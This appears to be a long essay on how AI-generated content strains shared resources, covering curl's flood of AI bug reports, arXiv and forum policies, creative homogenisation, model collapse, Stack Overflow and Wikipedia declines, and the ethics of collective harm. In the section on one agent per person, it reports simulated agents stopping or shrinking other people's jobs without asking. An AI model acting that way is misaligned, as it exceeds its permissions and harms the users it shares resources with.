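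The curl project used to pay a bounty of $500 to $10,000 for a real security flaw. Looking for one took skill and effort until people could ask a chatbot to do it. One report from May 2025 described an attack through a function that doesn't exist in curl and included faked output from a debugger. Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real flaw, but by early 2026 only about one in 20 or 30 did. If the team takes three hours to dismiss a false report (an invented figure), the time it spends on false reports for every real flaw rises from 15 hours at one in six to 72 hours at one in 25.

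The project ended the bounty at the start of February 2026. A few days later Stenberg wrote that early data suggested ending it might not make much difference. An audience member at his talk that month said their project had seen a 600% increase in such reports without ever offering a bounty.

Then the false reports almost stopped. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16%. He mostly credits better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, and maintainers of other projects noticed the same change. Ending the bounty may also have helped, but the tools improved at about the same time, so we can't tell from curl's experience how much.

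The work didn't get lighter, because far more reports arrived. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (2026). On one Thursday that month it received 18 in 24 hours, two months' worth at the rate of two years earlier, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. In October, about ten a day arrived over a weekend and the following days.

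People who dislike AI often tell Stenberg to ignore the slop, but in *ignore the slop* (2026) he says he can't, because ignoring a real vulnerability would leave curl's users exposed. He no longer calls the reports slop because they are mostly accurate. All of the hundreds of reports in the preceding months involved AI. He complains that they now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. A short summary by the sender would help a great deal.

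In November a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers judged that five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three of the others weren't bugs, and the last was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, calls the reports high quality but "way too eager" to label bugs as vulnerabilities. Problems found by machines also tend to be ones no user has run into. Almost two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing.

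Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (slides, October 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them all would cost $128,000 at half an hour of an engineer's time each, about 400 times the cost of the scan. Reviewing only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated as serious would cost about $36,000. But curl's experience suggests that AI tools often overstate how serious a problem is, so an engineer can't rely on the ratings to choose what to read.

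A count of hours also leaves out the main benefit of these reports, which is that a fix can protect everyone who runs curl. Stenberg says AI tools have helped him find more than 100 bugs that other methods missed. A developer of HAProxy, another widely used free program, commented under Stenberg's April post that his project was working through a long backlog of old bugs and might get fewer reports once it had cleared them. Stenberg also expects the reports to slow down eventually. If they are right, the heavy load is temporary, though it could still drive some maintainers to quit before it eases.

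### Research papers and their reviewers

People other than the author have long done much of the checking of research, usually without pay. In October 2025 the computer-science section of arXiv, a free archive where researchers post papers, stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. A review article summarises existing research, so a language model can produce a plausible one without anyone running an experiment. The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and described most as little more than annotated bibliographies.

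The rule saves time for arXiv's volunteer moderators, but it passes the checking on to peer reviewers, most of whom are also volunteers. It also delays good work, since a doctoral student who has written a useful review may now wait months for a journal's decision before she can post it on arXiv.

Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that researchers who started using language models then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over 50% more on two other archives. They studied about two million papers posted between 2018 and mid-2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of AI use, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. This fits Kostakos's point that polish no longer shows how much work went into a paper. However, the team inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts, and some researchers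 may have started using AI because they already had more to write up.

Researchers also review each other's papers. If everyone submits a third more papers, everyone has to review about a third more, unless journals reject more without review or use fewer reviewers for each. A researcher who saves a week of writing may therefore spend part of it reviewing other people's manuscripts.

### Help for writers and for checkers

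Some of the extra papers come from researchers who used to be at a disadvantage. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases, up to 89%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom presumably write in English as a second language. Reviewers may also find their papers easier to read than before. Rules that treat every sign of machine writing as carelessness would remove this benefit along with the low-quality text.

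AI can also reduce the recipient's work. Stenberg says that curl's security reports now often include a small program that triggers the bug, which makes it much easier to confirm that the bug exists. Writing this program used to be among the hardest parts of a report. The curl project has also added AI tools that analyse its code and review proposed changes.

But machine screening may change what people submit. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) gave people a real task online and told some of them that an AI, not a human, would judge their work. Those people produced more, but their work was worse than that of people who produced the same amount for a human judge. They were also more likely to use language models and other outside tools, although this didn't appear to explain the difference in quality. A journal that used AI for first decisions might therefore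 save editors time on each paper but receive more weak papers.

### Labels and detectors

LessWrong first asked authors who used AI to help them write to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. This fits Branwen's principle about effort, but moderators cannot know how long somebody spent. The forum also told authors to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice amounted to a ban on machine-written text. The moderators admit they enforced it mostly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

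LessWrong now requires authors to put machine-written text in a marked block that names the model. The rule also covers text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited, but not light editing, computer code or help with research. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector, including posts by established members, and the moderators decided to lower the threshold. They want posts to work as testimony, so that an author who is asked why she is so confident of something doesn't have to reply that she didn't write the sentence and doesn't really believe it.

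Some established authors objected. Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally, often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose and then edits the result. He thought the rule would force him to label several of his popular posts as machine-written, and said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. The moderators replied that his posts had scored zero on the detector and didn't need labels. A newcomer who works the same way is less likely to know whom to ask, and the forum is unlikely to approve a new member's post that consists mostly of marked blocks.

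The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, leaves more of the choice to readers. It first asked authors to disclose AI use. Some wrote disclosures they didn't need, while others posted low-effort machine-written text with a note claiming they had substantially edited it. In July 2026 the moderators replaced these disclosures with automatic labels from the detector Pangram, ranging from no label to almost entirely AI-written. They set the thresholds so that some posts with a little machine writing get no label, and authors can dispute a label. The EA Forum (2026) describes Pangram as "remarkably accurate" in its moderators' experience but doesn't report an error rate or how much reading time the labels save.

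Graphite found that the three detectors it tested wrongly flagged about 1.5% of human writing. At that rate, detectors would flag 15 of every 1,000 posts that people wrote themselves. The forums' definitions of machine-written text probably affect more newcomers than these errors do. If someone with good ideas and poor English has a model rewrite her paragraphs, the result counts as machine-written under LessWrong's rule, even if the detector works perfectly. The EA Forum encourages authors like her to use a model to correct grammar, but if the model redrafts the whole post, the post may still get a label that leads readers to skip it.

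Disclosing AI use has drawbacks for senders in other settings too. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) asked people to judge imagined messages, such as an apology, with or without a label saying that the sender had used AI. They thought the labelled messages revealed less about the sender's character. Choudhuri and colleagues cite other research in which disclosure made people trust the sender less and think her less competent. Senders therefore have a reason to withhold information that recipients want. When curl added a question about AI use to its report form, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting that they had used AI.

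The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared collection of tests for web browsers, allows contributors to write code with a model and encourages them to say how they used it. But in discussions, they must label machine-written text and put it in a collapsed section below their own words. Repeat offenders risk a ban. This addresses Stenberg's complaint about long reports without discouraging people from using AI to find and fix problems.

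### Identity checks, limits and fees

Bans work only if people can't easily come back. Curl tried banning people who sent careless AI reports, but they could open a new account the next day. Colleagues in an office can't do that, which may be why a bad reputation is more of a threat there. Since January 2026, people submitting to arXiv for the first time have needed a previous paper there or an endorsement from an established author in their field, because a university email address is no longer enough. This keeps out people who submit papers under invented names, but it is hardest on honest beginners who don't know anyone in the field.

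Projects can limit submissions without detecting AI use or relying on contributors to disclose it. In October 2026 curl reduced the number of proposed code changes that any contributor can have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, describes a steep rise in changes written partly with AI, many accompanied by long machine-written explanations. He suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes they are sending. Contributors who reach the limit must now finish one change before proposing another. This delays a skilled contributor with five good fixes but doesn't affect a newcomer with only one. It is too early to know how much time the maintainers will save.

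Since 26 October, the curl project has also asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that the key maintainers were overloaded and close to their limit. He doesn't expect each report to take less work, and he accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

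A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each bug report and paying back $20 if the bug turned out to be real. For a reporter whose chance of being right is p, the average gain in dollars is

20p − 10

A reporter who is right once in 25 times would lose $9.20 per report on average, which would discourage careless reports. But reporters break even only if half their reports are right. A careful newcomer who is right 40% of the time would lose an average of $2 per report, although that success rate is far better than the one in six that curl saw before the flood of machine-written reports. Paying $60 for each real bug would let a reporter who is right one time in six break even, but the project would need outside money if most reports turned out to be right. Even then, $10 is a lot in some countries, and first-time reporters may not know how likely they are to be right.

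## Effects that appear only when many people use the same models

Some effects of language models appear only when many people use the same model, unlike a false bug report, which wastes a maintainer's time even if nobody else sends one. For example, if ten thousand writers take plots from the same chatbot, readers may find that the new stories resemble each other, although each would have been fine by itself.

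### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone. The others could ask GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for a three-sentence starting idea, either once or up to five times. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

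Stories by writers who could ask a language model for five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they were. Writers who had done badly on an earlier creativity test gained the most, and those who had done well gained almost nothing.

The researchers also scored, from 0 to 100, how close each story's meaning was to the average of the others in its group. Offering writers one idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and offering five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are about a tenth of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by asking for ideas but readers get a narrower choice.

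A simple calculation shows why this takes many users. Suppose a model proposes the same plot half the time, and a share u of all writers use the first plot it gives them. The chance that two writers picked at random both have that plot is

(0.5 × u)²

Suppose two writers who use the same model have a 1 in 4 chance of producing matching text. If 2% of writers use the model, 1 in 10,000 pairs of writers will match because of it. If half of them use it, 1 in 16 pairs will. Having 25 times as many users produces 625 times as many matching pairs.

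A small number of other experiments support Doshi and Hauser's finding. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, or 0.66 without one extreme result. Both reductions are substantial. But *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of tasks, tools and users.

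The best reply is that the sameness comes from giving everyone the same tool set up in the same way. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the 2024 experiment with 300 plots from ten AI personas and concluded that designers can build variety in. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), mixed networks of people and AI at first wrote stories no more diverse than those from networks of people alone, but after repeated rounds their stories were the most diverse. Stories from AI-only networks started out the most diverse but became less so.

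*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* provides some evidence about images from outside the laboratory. After the free, open model Stable Diffusion came out, creators who adopted AI image tools contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't. For stories, the loss of variety has so far been shown only in experiments. The closest real-world evidence is Dolezal and colleagues' finding that machine-written web pages are slightly more alike in meaning than other pages.

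### Whether switching chatbots would help

Different chatbots can give similar answers, so switching between them may not help writers avoid the problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. For answers from different models, the averages were between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the model Qwen wrote identical mottos for a social media page about wealth and success.

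Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a proper baseline. The original study compared them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two descriptions of a phone case will share a subject and have similar vocabulary and length. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues now acknowledge in their paper that unrelated requests aren't a matched baseline.

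Both teams asked models for a metaphor about time. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so this example makes the problem look worse than it usually is. They found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so users don't have to wait for developers to retrain the models, though many people may never think to ask for variety.

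Neither team asked people for metaphors, so the studies can't show how much variety is lost when people ask a model. If 80% of people would also have said "river", the models would only be repeating a human habit.

### From chatbots into speech

People also pick up words that models overuse. In written text, these words may have been pasted from a model's output, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, studied about 737,000 hours of unscripted podcast conversation. They used other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release to estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without it. In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44% more common than estimated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT overused most, 28 became more common.

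The rise of "delve" didn't last. In the final six months of the data, its use was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a general sample. The decline began around the time OpenAI made a newer model free and people began to see "delve" as a sign of machine writing. "Meticulous", "boast" and "showcase" stayed more common.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two words, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time.

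*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found only a moderate rise of such words in speech and notes that some may already have been spreading before ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues' comparison partly accounts for this by matching each word's earlier trend. Their experiment also shows that a short conversation can change which word people choose, at least for a few minutes.

The spread of vocabulary from language models to people has been observed, but it is hard to call it a harm. People have long picked up words from books and broadcasts, and podcasters saying "meticulous" more often does not hurt anyone. It would matter more if opinions spread from a few companies' models in the same way, but these studies measured only words.

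### How rare things disappear from training data

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of web pages contain machine-written or machine-edited text, so a new model learns partly from what earlier models wrote. This can lead to a gradual loss of quality and variety, called model collapse.

Suppose a collection has 100 soup recipes, and one of them uses nettles. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new recipes, each with a 1% chance of using nettles. The chance that none of them does is

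0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the first model writes no nettle soup recipes, a second model trained only on the new recipes will have no examples of nettle soup and can't produce any for a third. The first model might write two or three by chance, but a later model can still write none, and after that they don't come back. Nettle soup has a 53% chance of having disappeared after two generations and about an 84% chance after ten. Tomato soup, with 30 recipes in the collection, is in little danger over that time. Rare recipes therefore tend to disappear first, and common ones take their place.

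Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 and published the best-known version of the result in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), they found that models eventually and inevitably degrade when each one learns only from synthetic data produced by earlier models.

But developers can keep the old web data when they train a new model, rather than replace it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared the two approaches using linear models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. The squared error grew in proportion to the number of generations when each generation's data replaced the last, but stayed below a fixed limit when the new data was added to the old.

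The soup recipes show why. If the original 100 stay in the collection, the nettle recipe can't disappear. Each new batch is also a smaller part of a growing collection, so an unlucky batch does less damage than the one before. If the error from the first batch counts as 1, the totals are

replacing the data: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … (no limit)

adding to the data: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

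Adding synthetic data to the original data keeps the error from growing without limit, but the error can still be up to 64% higher than with the original data alone. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) considers a harder case, in which the total amount of training data is fixed and synthetic text replaces some of the real text. The resulting model is generally worse than one trained only on real data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

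The two results are compatible because the researchers define "collapse" differently. Some use it to mean error that grows without limit, while others count any serious, lasting loss. *Position* (2025), which examines this dispute, argues that a steady share of real data is enough to prevent collapse in some settings but isn't always necessary.

Later work examines how much fresh human writing is needed to prevent collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) analyses training that adds new real data in every round, and derives a weight for that data above which collapse is effectively prevented. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple statistical model when generated data completely replaces real data, but finds that including even 1% real data changes the outcome.

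All of this evidence comes from mathematics and from experiments in which researchers controlled the training data. It doesn't show collapse in any chatbot that people use. Developers also filter the data they collect, and the simplest mathematical models don't include that filtering. Subjects that few people write about are probably most at risk, because a few thousand machine-written pages could easily outnumber the human-written ones.

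### Questions that people no longer ask in public

When a programmer asks a question on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, the answer stays there for everyone who later has the same problem. If she asks a chatbot instead, she may get her answer faster, but nobody else sees it. One private question hardly matters. If most programmers ask privately, though, the public collection grows more slowly. Model developers have used these answers as training data, so future models would also have fewer new answers to learn from.

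Posting on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 posts a week in the six months after ChatGPT's release, according to *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023). The study compared the site with four platforms where ChatGPT was less likely to replace human help and estimated that ChatGPT reduced posting by about 16% on average over the period. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 22% fewer answers after the release than before.

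The easiest questions were the first to decline. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to sort 54,600 questions posted between 2020 and 2025 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to less than 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Questions also shifted from popular subjects, on which models had plenty of text to learn from, to obscure ones. The researchers found no similar shift in subjects when they repeated that analysis for 2019 to 2022.

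These are shares, so they don't show that people ask more advanced questions than before. If the total number of questions has fallen by more than 72%, the number of advanced ones has fallen too, even though their share has more than tripled.

Losing easy questions may do little harm at first, because the old answers are still online and volunteers no longer have to keep explaining the same basics. It could do more harm with new programming tools, whose easy questions nobody has yet answered in public. Han and colleagues' results suggest that people still ask in public about subjects on which models have little information. That would help fill such gaps, but only if enough volunteers remain to answer.

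The number of public questions fell on Stack Overflow, partly because of ChatGPT, but this hasn't happened on every site. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) studied communities where people ask for information on Reddit, a large discussion site, and ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. The paper cites other research that found an 8.3% decline in Reddit's advice communities. These studies don't show that programmers now get worse answers.

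### Fewer readers for Wikipedia

People who write for Wikipedia usually start out as readers, and may begin by correcting a mistake they notice. Most donations come from appeals shown to readers. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports a warning from the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

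According to Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026), human page views on the site fell by 8% in 2025 and were down by 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. The 12.4 billion views in May 2026 were the fewest in any month since the current records began in 2015. Automated programs account for 35% of the site's traffic and 65% of the most expensive load on its servers.

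The best evidence that AI caused part of the decline comes from a comparison between languages. In May 2024 Google started showing Americans AI Overviews, machine-written summaries that appear above the search results. It didn't show them by default in Germany or France that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the German and French ones, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

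The effect on searches that showed a summary was probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. Google disputes how the study measures visits from search engines (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*). The study measures the effect of Google's decision to show summaries, since these searchers hadn't chosen to ask a model.

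Wikipedia's difficulties also began before ChatGPT. Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire" in *Wikipedia at 25*, an essay he wrote with the help of a chatbot (Henner, 2026). He thinks the deeper cause is that younger people scroll through short pieces of content and rarely search for articles. New registrations fell 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose 37%.

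*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models make it easier to start editing but also raise the standard that others expect. Readers and new contributors have both declined in number, but nobody has established how much of the decline in new contributors is due to AI. Henner thinks the articles are better than ever. If the encyclopedia suffers, it will probably do so slowly, as experienced editors leave and too few people replace them.

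### One agent for each person

Agents can get in each other's way even when each does a reasonable job for its own user. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in four simulated settings where people share something that can't satisfy everyone. In the first, between 4 and 16 researchers each have jobs to run overnight, but their shared token budget is too small to run them all. In the second, four programmers want their changes merged before a deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic has to fit in urgent patients. In the fourth, a group shares a food order or a booking.

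The researchers compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one for each person, that could message each other. The table shows how two of Anthropic's models did in the first three settings.

| Setting | Score | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as % of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
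| Token budget | Same | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code | Value of merged changes, as % of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| Merging code | Same | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | % of urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| Clinic | Same | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

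The teams failed for different reasons. With the token budget, agents in bigger groups often did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. With the shared orders, the special request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases it hadn't arrived by the time the agent paid.

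Simple changes solved much of this. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 46% when the researchers just reran them. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's team from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Adding a team leader helped with the token budget but not with the orders. So separate agents don't have to do worse, but someone has to notice the problem and work out which fix suits it.

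The comparison has limits. Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create conflicts, and the single agent had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests, which people may not want to share. They also didn't test human assistants, who might stall or miss messages too.

Agents that run the same model tend to make the same choice, which can cause problems when they share resources. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete with shared resources. When every agent in a group saw the same number in its instructions, groups using OpenAI's Sol completed an average of 5.1 jobs. When each agent saw a different number, they completed 7.3. Across all the groups, about as many agents asked for the most popular resource in both cases, but the different numbers kept the agents within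 a group from all making the same choice. Different numbers did not help groups using Anthropic's Haiku, whose agents all chose the same resource every time.

These losses have appeared only in simulations so far, but the conditions for them already exist. Several people's agents can add items to the same DoorDash food order or work on the same software project.

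## Whether it is wrong to add a share too small to notice

Someone who has seen the figures for one prompt may reason as follows:

1. My prompt makes no difference to the climate or to anyone's water supply.
2. An act that makes no difference does no harm.
3. So I have no reason to refrain from sending it.

Every other user can reason the same way, and if they all do, the total harm will be as large as if nobody had thought about it. Philosophers debated this puzzle long before chatbots existed, mostly in discussions of voting, eating meat and driving. Julia Nefsky says in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that morality would be powerless in a wide range of cases if nobody could say where the reasoning goes wrong. Bowman avoids the puzzle by denying that using electricity is harmful in itself, but most philosophers have addressed it directly.

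Much depends on whether "no difference" means no effect at all or one too small to notice. Masley's figure of 0.28 g of carbon dioxide per prompt is tiny but not zero, and his argument doesn't rely on it being zero.

### The harmless torturers

The best-known test case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand torturers each have one victim, who is attached to a machine. Each torturer turns the switch on that machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference to the victim's pain, but a thousand turns cause agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer the same agony as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

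Hardly anyone thinks it is acceptable for the torturers to use the new method. Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He also thought that pain can get worse without the victim noticing, which would mean that each torturer does some harm. But he knew that many people would reject this, and Vance (2025) quotes his remark that appealing to what groups do is "less controversial".

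Nefsky objects that this explanation doesn't settle who belongs to the group. A torturer can reply that pressing his button made no difference, so it wasn't one of the acts that together caused the agony.

Parfit gave up the explanation four years later. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough to explain why the torturers act wrongly. He imagines a torturer's innocent nephew who visits on a holiday, when nobody else is working, and presses the button once. Many people think the nephew does nothing wrong. But suppose the machines are already turned halfway up, either by other torturers or by a short circuit from lightning. The nephew's press does the same thing to the victims in both cases, so Parfit can't see why the presence of other torturers should matter.

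His notes for a missing part of the draft add that we can tell who belongs to the harmful group only by asking whose acts have real effects, however small. Once we know whose acts do, we no longer need the group to explain why those acts are wrong.

Parfit still thought it could help people to remember the harm their group does together. A driver in Los Angeles who doesn't repair his exhaust may find it hard to feel that he is doing anything serious, because he harms each neighbour so little. Parfit's better remedy is to imagine the same total harm falling on one person. Suppose 1,800 employees each send all their colleagues a pointless notice that takes two seconds to read. Everyone loses about an hour. Each sender has also taken about an hour in total from his colleagues, and Parfit would say this is as wrong as wasting an hour of one colleague's time. He allows that the sender may deserve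 less blame, because it takes less callousness to harm many people slightly than to harm one person more.

Brian Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that some of the machine's steps must make the pain worse, even if the victim can't tell which. If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, and it isn't. The victim's failure to notice a difference between two settings therefore doesn't show that they are equally painful.

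### One chance in a million

Other harms occur only in large steps, and for these the usual reply to the puzzle appeals to expected effects. The expected effect of an act is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. Parfit uses an example to explain why this should matter to someone deciding what to do. Ten miners are trapped by rising water, all in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine in either case. We should close the third, even though one of the other two would save all ten, because choosing either of those carries an even chance of losing everybody.

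Peter Singer applied this kind of reasoning to chickens in 1980. One new vegetarian probably won't change the number of chickens that farms raise. But if 10,000 vegetarians are enough to close a farm unit, each has some chance of being the one who brings the total to 10,000. Singer considers a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds as good as the certainty of saving ten. Shelly Kagan generalised the argument in 2011. If every *T*th purchase leads to an order for another *T* chickens, a customer who doesn't know where she is in the count has a 1 in *T* chance of causing *T* chickens to suffer.

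The same argument applies to data centres. Suppose a company builds one extra block of servers for every million units of demand, and that running the block does a million times as much harm as the average unit of demand, *h*. A user who adds one unit probably triggers nothing, but she has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the whole block:

expected harm = (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1,000,000 × h) = h

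So she can't excuse herself by saying that the company would almost certainly have built the same number of servers without her. But the calculation doesn't make her share larger than the average either. If *h* is 0.28 g of carbon dioxide, the expected harm is 0.28 g, and anyone who was content with that figure before shouldn't be alarmed by the small chance of causing a whole building full of servers to be built.

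### When there is capacity to spare

The equation assumes that the user has no idea how close demand is to the next block. Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, argues that people often know more than that. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest. If the man sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows all this can be almost certain that their purchase won't push sales past the 18,000 threshold.

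Suppose sales average 15,000 and follow a bell curve that puts about 95% of months within Richard's usual range. The chance that a particular customer buys the 18,001st shirt is then roughly 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of one purchase is that chance multiplied by 5,000 extra shirts, which is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. By Kagan's reasoning, it would be about one shirt.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar slack. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat for dog food, and ranchers facing bad prices may feed their cattle less before they breed fewer cattle. He extends the argument to household electricity and says turning off the lights has essentially no expected effect on how much power stations produce.

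The electricity example is his weakest, because a shop can throw away unsold meat but a grid has to generate power as people use it. Leaving a lamp on slows the generators by an immeasurably small amount, and control systems make them burn more fuel once these shortfalls build up. A prompt also makes a chip draw more power for a moment. It may add less than the average energy per prompt, since that average includes servers that would have been running anyway, but the grid has no stock of unsold electricity to absorb the extra demand.

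Budolfson's argument is stronger for new servers. While memory chips are scarce and companies are buying every server they can get, one more prompt can't make them buy another. It can only take computing time from some other use.

Hedden replies that slack moves thresholds but doesn't remove them. If a company can absorb more demand before it builds, it will probably build more when it does, so one person's use is less likely to trigger construction but would have a larger effect if it did. He also thinks Budolfson doesn't look far enough ahead. A rancher may raise as many cattle as he can afford this year whatever the price, but a poor year leaves him with less money for the next, and may persuade somebody else to invest in sheep. This supports Joshi's worry about usage statistics, because investors decide years in advance how much to put into data centres.

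Richard's customers can dismiss the threshold only because, in Budolfson's example, they know exactly where it is. Hedden points out that nobody, not even an industry expert, knows this about the world's chicken farms over the long run. Richard Yetter Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, adds that demand is hard to predict when many people are reconsidering their habits at once. Demand for chatbots has been hard to predict too, since no bell curve drawn around ChatGPT's 2023 user numbers would have included today's.

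*Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (Chappell, 2021) calls it a fallacy to treat a tiny chance as no chance. It also rejects the idea that a system can respond to large changes but not small ones, since enough small changes make a large one. Both criticisms count against the puzzle's first step, but they don't refute Budolfson's more careful claim that the expected effect can be far below the average. Whether it is depends on the facts of each industry. For most users, who know nothing about a company's building plans, the average is still the sensible long-run estimate, though it may be too high while chips are scarce.

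### Ms Lavish and Ms Green

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky thinks the appeal to expected effects fails even if the arithmetic is correct. She describes two women. Ms Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away many weekends and drives her SUV along a scenic road for fun nearly every Sunday. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and mostly walks, cycles or takes public transport. Occasionally she drives her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods for a hike.

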